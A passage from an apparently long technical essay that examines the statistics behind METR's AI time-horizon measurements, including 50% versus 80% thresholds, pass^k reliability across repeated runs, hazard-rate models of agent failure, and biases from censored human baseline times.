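The spread in difficulty can't produce a gap that large by itself. Its effect is greatest if a model always solves tasks below some difficulty and never solves those above it. The typical 80% horizon is then the same as the 50% horizon, but the marginal 80% horizon is the length at which 80% of tasks fall below the limit. If difficulty is normally distributed, the average task of that length is 0.84 standard deviations below the limit, which makes the marginal horizon shorter by a factor of $4.7^{0.84}$, or 3.7. The rest of the gap probably comes from another feature of Moss's model, which lets tasks differ in how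 sharply they separate strong models from weak ones.

Kwa and Barry replied that METR's curve is already close to the marginal definition. METR fits it to all attempts at all tasks, so at a length of one hour it has to match the average result over easy and hard one-hour tasks. The spread in difficulty flattens the slope. For example, if success on each task fell with a slope of 1, a 4.7-fold spread would reduce the slope over the whole set to about 0.7. Moss conceded that METR does not estimate the typical horizon, but doubted that a curve can capture the marginal one without explicitly averaging over the spread.

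All three agree that the marginal horizon is the useful one, since a user who knows only a task's length can't tell whether it is easy or hard for that length, but they disagree about how long the horizon is. Barry's own Bayesian model gave marginal 80% horizons for the best recent models that were about twice METR's, while Moss's were many times shorter than METR's. Barry guessed that the difference came from tasks whose length METR had only estimated, because Moss treated errors in those estimates as real variation in difficulty, which would make the spread too large. This explanation is plausible, but neither model has settled the question, and estimates of the 80% horizon that differ by more than a factor of ten are too imprecise to determine what a company could safely delegate.

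### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Moss, Barry and METR all assume that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 26 models. They began with the one-slope logistic curve that had done best in Barry's comparison and replaced the logarithm of time with a flexible function $f$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t),$$

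where $\alpha_j$ is the ability of model $j$. The function $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can only rise. Kwa had recommended splines for measuring high success rates, and Barry had tried them without success, but he fitted a separate spline to each model. Sharing one among all 26 models gives it far more data.

Their second version is an item-response model. Each task has its own difficulty, which depends on $f$, on its family and on chance. The version also allows the results of repeated attempts at a task to be correlated, which they clearly are. In 83% of pairs of an AI model and a task, all the attempts had the same result. If METR's curve were right and attempts were independent, only about 60% would have. To get each AI model's success curve, they average over the spread in task difficulty, so their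 horizons are marginal in Moss's sense.

In both versions, $f$ is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes. Tasks of those lengths are all about equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

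The flat stretch also makes any horizon inside it hard to measure. If the slope near the 50% mark is 0.6, a 5-percentage-point error in a model's success rate makes the horizon wrong by a factor of 1.4. If the slope is 0.1, that factor rises to 7. Some of the new estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The same problem may affect the 80% horizons of stronger models, such as METR's 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 27 minutes for Opus 4.5.

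To compare the fits, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They used four scoring rules, two of which directly measured the accuracy of the 50% and 80% horizons, and three ways of weighting the tasks. Both new versions did better than the one-slope logistic curve on all twelve combinations of scoring rule and weighting. These twelve comparisons use the same data, so they are not independent, and for most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the three curves are nearly the same, so the new method hardly changes the recent end of METR's chart.

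They also found that METR's horizons match the ability scores $\alpha_j$ from the item-response model almost perfectly once both are on the same scale ($R^2 = 0.996$). METR's horizons match the new model's horizons less closely. METR's chart may therefore be better read as a chart of general ability on these tasks than as a literal chart of task lengths. An ability score draws on a model's results on every task, so a local kink in $f$ barely affects it. But nobody knows whether $f$ will stay straight if the suite grows to include tasks that take several days, and a straight-line fit would not reveal a new flat stretch there.

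### The case against 50%

Critics object mainly to the threshold itself. After METR published a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, called 50% "a low bar". He argued that reliability is the central weakness of generative AI, and that a chart with a 50% threshold doesn't measure it. He also argued that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at a threshold of 80% or 95%, in reply to commentators who had said that Mythos had "broken" the chart by solving nearly everything in the suite. A year earlier, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, he and Ernest Davis had objected to the 50% criterion and to using human time to measure difficulty.

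METR prefers 50% mostly for statistical reasons. Item-response theory conventionally defines a test-taker's ability as the difficulty at which they have a 50% chance of success. Kwa and colleagues also reported 80% horizons as a check on the trend, but judged that they had too few tasks to measure success rates such as 95% reliably. Kwa later estimated that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths. Even with that many, a model that met the threshold exactly would fail only about three tasks in each range. Fewer than 1% of the tasks could have faults such as broken instructions or graders. If such faults made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

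These reasons explain why METR can't measure 99% reliability with its current suite, but they don't make 50% the right threshold for a user. Kwa agrees with Marcus on that point. He writes that a 50% horizon of X hours does not mean people can delegate tasks shorter than X hours to an AI, and that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

Marcus is also right that the 80% horizon has more headroom. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos an 80% horizon of 4 hours, well within the range of METR's tasks, whereas its 50% horizon is near the suite's upper limit. But more headroom doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. For Opus 4.6, the choice of curve changed the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon, because METR calculates the 80% value from its curve's slope, which depends partly on failures at trivial tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's results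 suggest that METR could get a better 80% estimate from the same runs with a shared spline.

### How the threshold affects the trend

In logarithms, the formula for the $p$-horizon is

$$\ln(p\text{-horizon}) = \ln h + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right).$$

If newer models have the same slope as older ones, the second term is constant, and the 80% line on METR's chart runs parallel to the 50% line, with the same doubling time but a delay. At a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, or two doublings behind. At 0.6, it is 3.3 doublings behind. If slopes fall from 1 to 0.6, then relative to the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon loses 1.3 doublings, about nine months of progress at the rate in the original paper, and the 95% horizon loses 2.8 doublings.

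For the models in that paper, Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled every 207 days at 50% success and every 204 days at 80%, although the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. Witkin thinks we can learn almost nothing about real work from the chart, but accepts in *Against the METR graph* that the rate of improvement is similar at both thresholds.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons looked wider in later models, at nearly 11-fold for Opus 4.5 and about tenfold for Opus 4.6. This could mean that newer models improved more in the length of tasks they can sometimes complete than in reliability. But with one slope for all models, the gap for Opus 4.6 is 5.2-fold, in the middle of the original range. METR's figures for Mythos, at least 16 hours and 4 hours, put its gap at fourfold or more. Noisy slope estimates may therefore explain the wider gap. A shared slope can't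 test whether the trend differs between thresholds, because it forces the doubling time to be the same at each one. The best evidence that the trend holds at both thresholds is still the original comparison, which used a separate slope for each model.

Other changes to the analysis also affect the estimated horizons more than their trend. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about human completion times. Each change moved the doubling time by less than 10%, but some moved the horizons by a factor of two or more. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth either.

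Data from inside AI companies suggest that the threshold may matter more outside METR's suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI did not fit METR's curve to these figures, but the two success rates for each month are just enough to fit it if each range is represented by the geometric mean of its endpoints.

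| Logistic curve through OpenAI's two points | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Slope β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, somewhat faster than METR's original trend, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. Success on long tasks rose more than the March slope would predict, which flattened the curve and limited growth in the 80% horizon. The 80% values are very rough because they come from extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a quarter of an hour. Part of the flattening may also come from the two-parameter formula, which can make progress on long tasks look like a lack of progress on short ones.

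Naam used more of OpenAI's data and reached a similar conclusion. He put the 80% horizon at 16 minutes after raising OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at about 9 minutes on similar data from Google. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Researchers chose which tasks to give to an AI, and the task lengths are estimates, so these results differ from METR's in much more than the success threshold. But they show that a doubling time measured at 50% can't simply be applied to 80% on a different set of tasks.

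## Success on every attempt: tau-bench and repeated runs of METR's tasks

A model that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks may fail the same 20% every time or a different 20% on each attempt. METR's 80% horizon is the same in both cases, but pass^k, the probability that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, differs.

*τ-bench* ("tau-bench"; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k along with a simulated test of customer service. The work came from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. In each task, a language model plays a customer with written instructions, for example to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed for the cheapest version. The agent talks to the customer, follows a policy document, and can read and change a database of orders or flights. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent's replies contain the information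 the customer needed. This check misses some mistakes, such as when an agent breaks the policy by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm, but still passes.

The team ran the agent at a temperature of 0 and the customer at 1, so attempts at the same task differed mainly in how the customer worded the request. The best agent, GPT-4o, passed 61.2% of its attempts on the 115 retail tasks and 35.2% on the 50 airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Pass^8 would have been 2% if all the retail tasks had been equally hard, and 61% if GPT-4o had always solved some tasks and never solved the others.

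Some failures come from flaws in the test. GPT-4o failed 40 of a sample of 115 retail conversations, and in 4 of those 40 the customer's instructions contained a typo or an ambiguity, which the team then fixed. Pass^k magnifies the effect of any random flaws that remain. If the simulated customer misled the agent in 3% of conversations, a perfect agent would pass 97% of its attempts, but its pass^8 would be only 78%.

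### Estimating pass^k from n attempts

For a task with $c$ successes in $n$ attempts, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k with

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

and average the result over the tasks. This is the share of all possible picks of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. It is unbiased for the same reason as the formula for pass@k, the chance of at least one success, and it also needs $n$ to be at least $k$.

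With six successes in eight attempts, there are 15 ways to pick four successes and 70 ways to pick any four attempts, so the estimate of pass^4 is $15/70 = 0.214$. The plug-in estimate is $(6/8)^4 = 0.316$. If the true success probability is 0.75, the plug-in estimate equals the true pass^4 for this result, but it averages 0.393 over all possible results of eight attempts. It is too high on average because $p^k$ is convex, as $(1-p)^k$ was for pass@k.

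Averaging the success rates over the tasks and then raising the average to the power $k$ causes the opposite error. Both errors have the reverse sign for pass@k.

### Results on newer tests

Frontier models now routinely pass more than 80% of single attempts on the older τ-bench tasks. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, a 2026 successor, corrects faults in those tasks and adds a harder test, τ-Banking, in which the agent must find the bank's rules among 698 documents. The table shows τ-Banking results from Sierra's *τ-knowledge* and two baselines from CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, which reports pass^3 for another set of agent tasks. The last column is the pass^1 score raised to the power $k$.

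| Test and model | pass^1 | pass^k | pass^k if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, GPT-4o (2024) | 61.2% | under 25% (k = 8) | 2.0% |
| τ-Banking, GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (k = 4) | 0.4% |
| τ-Banking, GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (k = 4) | 2.0% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5.2 | 68% | 53% (k = 3) | 31% |
| CAR-bench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 58% (k = 3) | 30% |

Dividing pass^4 by pass^1 gives the chance that three more attempts at a task will all succeed after one success. On τ-Banking, this chance rose from 36% for GPT-5.2 to 55% for GPT-5.5, though some of the increase may be because Sierra ran GPT-5.5 at a higher reasoning setting. Qwen3.8 Max has since reached 51.3% on τ-Banking on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, but that score alone doesn't show how consistent the model is.

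On CAR-bench, GPT-5.2 is one point ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on single attempts but five points behind on pass^3. The metric can also change the size of a gap. In *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of programming in a specialised language for business software, Opus 4.6 beats Opus 4.5 by 5.3 points on average success and by 11.9 points on pass^5. A small increase in a task's success probability $p$ raises $p^5$ by $5p^4$ times as much, so pass^5 magnifies improvements on tasks where $p$ is already above 0.67 and shrinks improvements on harder tasks.

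### How often METR's runs agree

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) objects that METR ignores how much results vary between repeated runs in its time-horizon analysis. But METR has published results for individual runs, so other researchers have been able to study that variation.

Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's repeated runs, all runs had the same outcome for 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% expected from METR's curve if runs were independent. Much of the expected agreement comes from tasks far from the model's horizon. At a success probability of 0.95, eight independent runs would all succeed 66% of the time, but at 0.5 they would all have the same outcome less than 1% of the time. The extra agreement must mean either that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty or that something else makes runs of the same task turn out alike.

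Nguyen and Fithian's item-response model allows for both. Repeated runs could agree more than task difficulty explains because a task happens to suit one AI model. A correlation parameter accounts for this extra agreement. It also reduces the weight of model-task pairs with many runs, since later runs mostly repeat the earlier results.

Business tasks show a similar pattern. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 attempts at each of 507 simulated workflows, such as handling bookings. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its attempts, with a standard error of 1.9 points. If all 10,140 attempts had been independent, the standard error would have been below 0.5 points, so most of the variation is between tasks.

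*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an October 2026 preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría to express the differences between METR's tasks in terms of task length. Merlet Echavarría calculated the task length at which there is a 50% chance that all four of four runs succeed. On average across models, this length was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in METR's older data and 2.39 times shorter in the January 2026 data.

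The two horizons would be equal if each model always solved some tasks and never solved the others. If tasks of the same length were instead all equally hard, a model would succeed on all four runs half the time at the task length where its single-run success rate is 84%. On METR's curve, that length is one-fifth of the 50% horizon at a slope of 1, and one-sixteenth at a slope of 0.6. The measured ratio therefore suggests that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, although chance still affects many runs.

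### A half-life for AI agents

Those differences became important in a debate about why models fail at long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of work as measured by the time a person would need. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon $h$ works like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

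$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many sequential steps, that failing any step fails the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The formula gives an 80% horizon of $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 = 0.32$ times the 50% horizon. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He judged by eye that exponential curves fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curves did, and he called for a formal comparison. He preferred the exponential curves because they have one parameter instead of two, but he did not claim that the hazard was exactly constant.

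People's results did not fit a constant hazard rate. They completed about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that take 12 hours. Ord writes that a constant hazard would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the correct prediction is 0.4%, and people differ from the pattern even more than he thought. He suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the curve may combine people of different ability.

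According to Zhao, Fergus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves, $S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^\kappa}$, to success rates at different task lengths in January 2026. The scale $s$ sets the typical length at which a model fails. The hazard stays constant during a task if the shape $\kappa$ is 1 and declines if $\kappa$ is smaller. Hamilton estimated $\kappa$ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. In February, Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents' hazard rates probably decline as a task goes on.

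For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant hazard gives an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours and a 99% horizon of 10 minutes. With a Weibull shape parameter of 0.6, these fall to 1.8 hours and 37 seconds.

### Why the curve cannot settle the question

A curve with a declining hazard doesn't show that the hazard declines within any task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and eight hours on the other half. Across all tasks, it fails 29% of the time within the first hour. At longer task lengths, almost all of its successes come from the tasks with the eight-hour half-life, so lengthening a task from eight hours to nine lowers the overall success rate by only 9% of its value. The combined hazard falls by more than two thirds, although the hazard within each group of tasks is constant.

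Ord's original paper mentions this possibility in a footnote, and Zhao shows how far it extends. In his model, a task of length $t$ has success probability $e^{-Z(t/s)^k}$, where $Z$ is the difficulty of that particular task. The shape parameter $k$ determines whether the hazard declines ($k < 1$), stays constant ($k = 1$), or rises ($k > 1$) during a task.

Zhao proves that, with suitable differences in $Z$, any $k$ equal to or greater than METR's slope $\beta$ can produce exactly METR's curve. Claude Opus 4.6 has a slope of about 0.6, so its curve could come from a declining, constant or rising hazard, and running more tasks once each would not show which. A slope above 1 would rule out a constant or declining hazard, but most recent models have slopes below 1.

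### What a second run adds

Two runs of the same task have the same difficulty $Z$, so the chance that both succeed is $e^{-2Z(t/s)^k}$. The only change from the formula for one run is the 2 in the exponent, and lengthening the task by a factor of $2^{1/k}$ would have exactly the same effect. This is true whatever the value of $Z$, so it is also true of the average over all tasks:

$$\text{pass}^2(t) = \text{pass}^1\big(2^{1/k}\,t\big).$$

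If the hazard is constant, a model is as likely to succeed twice in two runs of a one-hour task as to succeed once at a two-hour task of the same kind, so the 50% horizon for two successes in two runs is half the ordinary one. It is shorter than half if the hazard declines, because failure is then less likely in the second hour of a long task than in the first, and longer than half if the hazard rises.

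When runs agree more, the two horizons are closer together, which points to a rising hazard. Agreement between runs shows that tasks differ a lot in difficulty, and those differences flatten the overall curve. Success on each individual task must therefore fall more steeply with length to produce the slope METR observes.

Merlet Echavarría's ratios can be read the same way. If the hazard were constant, the horizon for success on all four runs would be 4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. The observed factors are 2.33 and 2.39, which correspond to a $k$ of about 1.6.

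### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao fitted METR's logistic curve to each model's single-run results, then measured how far the curve had to shift to match the results for pairs of runs. He used 33 models from METR's older release of 170 tasks and 20 from the current release of 228. The releases share 155 tasks, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. The intervals come from resampling families of similar tasks.

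For Opus 4.6, the ordinary horizon is 1.4 times as long as the horizon for two successes, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 1.9. This ratio corresponds to a $k$ of about 1.9, which means a rising hazard, although the single-run curve alone suggests a declining one.

No model has an interval entirely above 2 in any of the analyses that Zhao counts as evidence, so there is no sign of a declining hazard. A declining hazard is still possible, because many of the intervals extend above 2. The table shows how many frontier models, defined by Zhao as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, have intervals entirely below 2.

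| Data used | Older release | Current release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | too few data | 0 of 6 |

The last two rows weaken the case considerably. Smaller samples explain some of the change because they widen the intervals, but the estimates also change. In the current release, the median factor across all eligible models is 1.6 with all tasks, 1.7 with measured times and 2.0 with estimated times. The figure for all tasks is lower than both of the others, so mixing the two kinds of task may create part of the apparent rise, although fewer models had enough data for the estimated times. Zhao lists errors in human times and the mix of tasks as possible explanations, but could not confirm either.

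The estimate also assumes that the single-run curve is logistic. A logistic curve misses the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, though this may matter little for the strongest models. When Zhao tried a curve with no fixed shape, the intervals all included 2 and were too wide to be informative. He also estimated $k$ from sets of three runs, which should agree with the estimate from pairs if his statistical model is correct. The two estimates differed significantly for 5 of the 20 AI models in the current release, whereas chance alone would produce about one such difference. Only one of the five was a frontier model.

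### Correlated runs

Zhao's formula assumes that runs of a task are independent once the task's difficulty is fixed. Runs that METR launched together might violate this assumption, for example because they used the same faulty server. The extra agreement between their results would look like evidence of a rising hazard. In one of Zhao's examples, a correlation of 0.1 between runs lowers the estimated factor from the correct value of 1.41 to 1.30.

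Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches, with a gap of at least an hour between start times marking a new batch. For Opus 4.6, the interval widened to between 1.2 and 2.1, which is consistent with a constant hazard. This method removes correlation within a batch but not the effect of faults that persist across batches.

He also calculated how much correlation would be needed to explain the frontier results without a rising hazard. In the current release, the required correlation ranges from 0.26 to 0.65, depending on the model, but he estimates the extra correlation within batches at around zero, with an interval entirely below 0.26. In the older release, the correlation could still be large enough to explain the results, so only the pairs from different batches are reliable evidence. The test is also weak, detecting a difference at most 13% of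 the time in simulations with a true extra correlation of 0.1.

### Dropping tasks that everyone solves

Evaluators sometimes drop tasks that every model solves, or that none does, because they don't help rank models. This distorts any measure of agreement between runs. Suppose a model always solves 40 tasks, never solves another 40 and has a 50% chance of solving each of the last 20. Its pass^1 is 50% and its pass^4 is 41%. If the other models get the same results on the first 80 tasks and the evaluator drops those tasks, pass^1 remains 50% but pass^4 falls to 6%.

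In the hazard analysis, this makes the hazard appear to decline. In another of Zhao's examples, filtering raises the estimated factor from the correct value of 2 to 3.2. He reports results with such filters for comparison but doesn't count them as evidence. Repeating some tasks more often than others can cause a similar error if the choice of which tasks to repeat depends on both difficulty and length, since the analysis can't include tasks with only one run.

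### Rising hazard or harder tasks

A $k$ above 1 has two possible explanations. Agents may become more likely to fail as they work through a task, perhaps because small errors accumulate. Alternatively, difficulty for an AI may grow faster than the time a human needs, so that a two-hour task is more than twice as demanding as a one-hour task from the start. The first explanation assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a two-hour task. METR's data can't test that assumption because they don't include the same task at two lengths.

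The answer would affect how people use agents. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance on a task, and someone splits the task into two halves that are each as easy as a separate task of half the length. The chance that both halves succeed is 69% with a $k$ of 1.9, 50% with a constant hazard, and 40% with a $k$ of 0.6. But if long tasks are more demanding than short ones, cutting one in half might produce two unusually difficult short tasks, with no gain in the success rate. Zhao proposes running the same task repeatedly, cutting runs off at several lengths and deliberately inserting errors in some to see whether agents recover.

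## Human completion times taken only from people who succeed

METR's horizons depend on how long each task takes a person. For most of the tasks, METR pays skilled people to make timed attempts, which it calls baselines. It then estimates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. If one person finishes in two hours, another finishes in eight and a third gives up after seven, the task counts as four hours long because the third attempt is excluded.

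Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out failed attempts. Working out how success rises with time spent on each task would take far more attempts than METR could collect. Many people also seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to AI models, such as boredom, interruptions or too little expertise in the field. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, and models look weaker as a result.

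### Attempts, pay and time limits

SWAA, one of three sets of tasks in the original suite, has 66 single-step questions that METR employees answered, usually in seconds. They succeeded on 236 of 249 attempts. METR had raised this success rate by dropping five other questions because more than one person had failed them.

HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Contractors made about 460 attempts at these tasks, and 286 succeeded. METR paid them for up to eight hours per attempt.

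RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research tasks, in which people had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. METR set the length of every task at eight hours and the pass mark at the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours. People weren't graded as passing or failing, so nobody was left out of this average for failing. But they could use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

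According to Witkin, HCAST paid people \$50 to \$100 an hour plus two bonuses. Anyone who succeeded at a task got half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on it, and the fastest person got their full rate multiplied by that average. Witkin objects that hourly pay rewards slow work, but it does so only for people who don't expect to win the bonus for being fastest. On a task that takes four hours on average, someone earning \$100 an hour would gain \$100 by working an extra hour but could lose the \$400 bonus.

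Kwa and colleagues describe a different problem with the same scheme. Because the bonuses depended on success, a contractor who got stuck could often expect to earn more by guessing or giving up and moving on to another task.

METR had to estimate the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks, using the lengths of similar tasks that people had completed and the times of people who had checked the tasks under looser conditions. Estimates are much more common among long tasks. In the January 2026 suite, METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 6 of 14 in the original suite. An update in November 2026 added tasks with far longer estimated lengths, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

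### What an eight-hour limit does to the average

Suppose the time that people need for a task is lognormal with a median of 10 hours, and the logarithm of the time has a standard deviation of 0.78. Everyone stops at eight hours. On the log scale, the limit is $(\ln 8 - \ln 10)/0.78 = -0.29$ standard deviations from the median, so about 39% of people finish. Their average log time is

$$\ln 10 - 0.78\,\frac{\phi(-0.29)}{\Phi(-0.29)} = 1.53,$$

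where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is the share of it below a given point. The geometric mean of the successful times is therefore $e^{1.53} = 4.6$ hours, less than half the true median. Hiring more people would not help, since the extra finishers would also average 4.6 hours.

The table repeats the calculation for other tasks with the same spread. The last column assumes that three people attempt the task.

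| True median | Share who finish in 8 hours | Geometric mean of finishers | Chance that nobody finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours | below 0.1% |
| 5 hours | 73% | 3.5 hours | 2% |
| 10 hours | 39% | 4.6 hours | 23% |
| 20 hours | 12% | 5.5 hours | 68% |
| 40 hours | 2% | 6.0 hours | 94% |

The error grows with the length of the task. If all task lengths came from people who finished, the measured horizon of a model whose true horizon doubled twice, from 5 hours to 20, would rise only from 3.5 hours to 5.5. Most tasks with a median completion time of 20 hours or more would have no finishers, so their lengths would need estimates.

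*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives a more extreme example, in which one task takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and another takes anywhere from 1 to 100, with all times equally likely. With a strict eight-hour limit, the successful times would look about the same for both tasks, averaging about four hours. But 78% of people would finish the first task and only 7% the second, so most of the information about which task is longer is in the failures.

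### Using the unfinished attempts

A censored lognormal fit, which is closely related to the Tobit model in economics, keeps the unfinished attempts as right-censored observations. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log times, the likelihood is

$$\prod_{\text{finished}} \frac{1}{\sigma t_i}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\ln t_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\;\prod_{\text{unfinished}}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln c_j-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

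where $t_i$ is the time of a person who finished and $c_j$ is the time at which another person stopped. The evaluator chooses the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ that maximize it, and $e^{\mu}$ is the estimated median.

In the 10-hour example, the 61% who stopped at eight hours would have needed a geometric mean of 16.3 hours, and the fit in effect assigns them that time. Averaging the logarithms of 4.6 and 16.3 hours, with weights of 39% and 61%, gives the correct 10 hours. Counting the stopped attempts as eight hours would give only 6.5 hours.

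With about three attempts per task, an evaluator can't estimate a separate $\sigma$ for each task and would have to use one value for the whole suite. If nobody finishes a task, the likelihood keeps rising as $\mu$ increases, so the attempts give only a lower limit on the task's length, and any specific estimate has to rely on assumptions about how long such tasks usually are.

### When people quit for lack of skill

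The censored fit assumes that everyone who stopped would have finished with more time. Suppose instead that half of the people lack the skill to do a task, while the other half need a median of four hours, with the same spread as before. About 41% of all the people finish within eight hours, and METR's rule gives their geometric mean, 3.1 hours. With $\sigma$ fixed at 0.78, the censored fit gives 7.8 hours, which is further from the four-hour median because the fit treats the people who would never finish as slow workers.

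Early quitting causes the opposite error. If people give up after an hour because they see they are doing badly, the fit treats them as being as likely to finish as those still working at that point, so its estimate of completion time is too low.

METR's contractors failed about half of the tasks rated at 1.5 hours, mostly for reasons other than the time limit. If time had been their only obstacle, 98% would have finished such a task within eight hours, given a log standard deviation of 0.78, and 90% would have finished even if the true median were three hours. A fit that treated every failure as censored would therefore greatly overestimate the lengths of these tasks. To avoid this, the evaluator would need to know why each person stopped. They could then treat only the people who ran out of time as censored and separately estimate what share of people can do the task.

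Some failures result from the task itself, though. Kwa and colleagues mention tasks that require guessing. If everyone works for three hours and only a third guess correctly, METR's rule gives a task length of three hours. A company that hired one person after another until somebody succeeded would pay for nine hours of work on average. A model that solves this task has arguably done more than three hours of work.

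*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with the human success rate at each task length instead of with a fixed 50%, so that failed human attempts count. It projects that models will reach human-level horizons on that measure around 2026 or 2027. METR gives the human success rates little weight because participants had an incentive to quit. Kwa and colleagues note that people paid for up to eight hours should have a horizon of about eight hours, so they consider the measured 1.5 hours artificially low. A model that matches the measured horizon could still fall short of people who have a good reason to keep going.

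### Why the longest tasks are probably overestimates

Barry's analysis for METR also estimated the size of random errors in task lengths, which have a different effect from selection. Among tasks with several successful baselines, a single person's time varied around the task's typical time with a log standard deviation of 0.78, so about 80% of times were within a factor of 3 of it. Averaging three people's times reduces the log standard deviation to 0.45. For tasks with both an estimate and successful baselines, the log standard deviation of the estimates' errors was 1.05, which puts 80% of the estimates within a factor of 4.

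Both figures could be too low for long tasks because they come from successful attempts, and a time limit excludes the slowest people. In the 10-hour example, the finishers' log times have a standard deviation of only 0.43, although the true value is 0.78. METR also can't check its estimates for tasks that nobody has completed.

When lengths contain random errors, the tasks at the top of the list are there partly because their errors were positive. Suppose true lengths are lognormal with a median of one hour and a log standard deviation of 1.5. A task estimated at 20 hours, with an error of 1.05, has an expected log length of

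$$\frac{1.5^2}{1.5^2+1.05^2}\times\ln 20 = 2.01,$$

which corresponds to 7.5 hours. If the 20 hours were instead the average of three people's times, unaffected by any limit, the same calculation would give 15.6 hours. METR's reliance on estimates for 26 of its 31 longest tasks therefore matters a good deal.

As a first check, Barry capped all task lengths at eight hours. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%, with smaller effects on older models and on 80% horizons. Because some horizons stayed above eight hours, he concludes that gross overestimates of the longest tasks' lengths don't explain the high values. But when no task is longer than eight hours, a horizon above eight hours comes from extending the fitted curve, so this check can't confirm that models complete longer tasks.

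### Adding noise in order to remove it

Barry's second check was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It adds more errors to the task lengths, because the existing ones can't be removed, and measures how the horizon changes.

He first multiplied the lengths by random errors of the kind he had estimated, with a variance on the log scale $\lambda$ times as large as the variance already present. He made 200 noisy copies of the data at each value of $\lambda$ and recalculated the horizons. He then fitted

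$$\frac{\text{horizon with added noise}}{\text{original horizon}} = e^{b\lambda}$$

and extended the curve back to $\lambda = -1$, at which the added variance exactly cancels the original. The corrected horizon is the original multiplied by $e^{-b}$.

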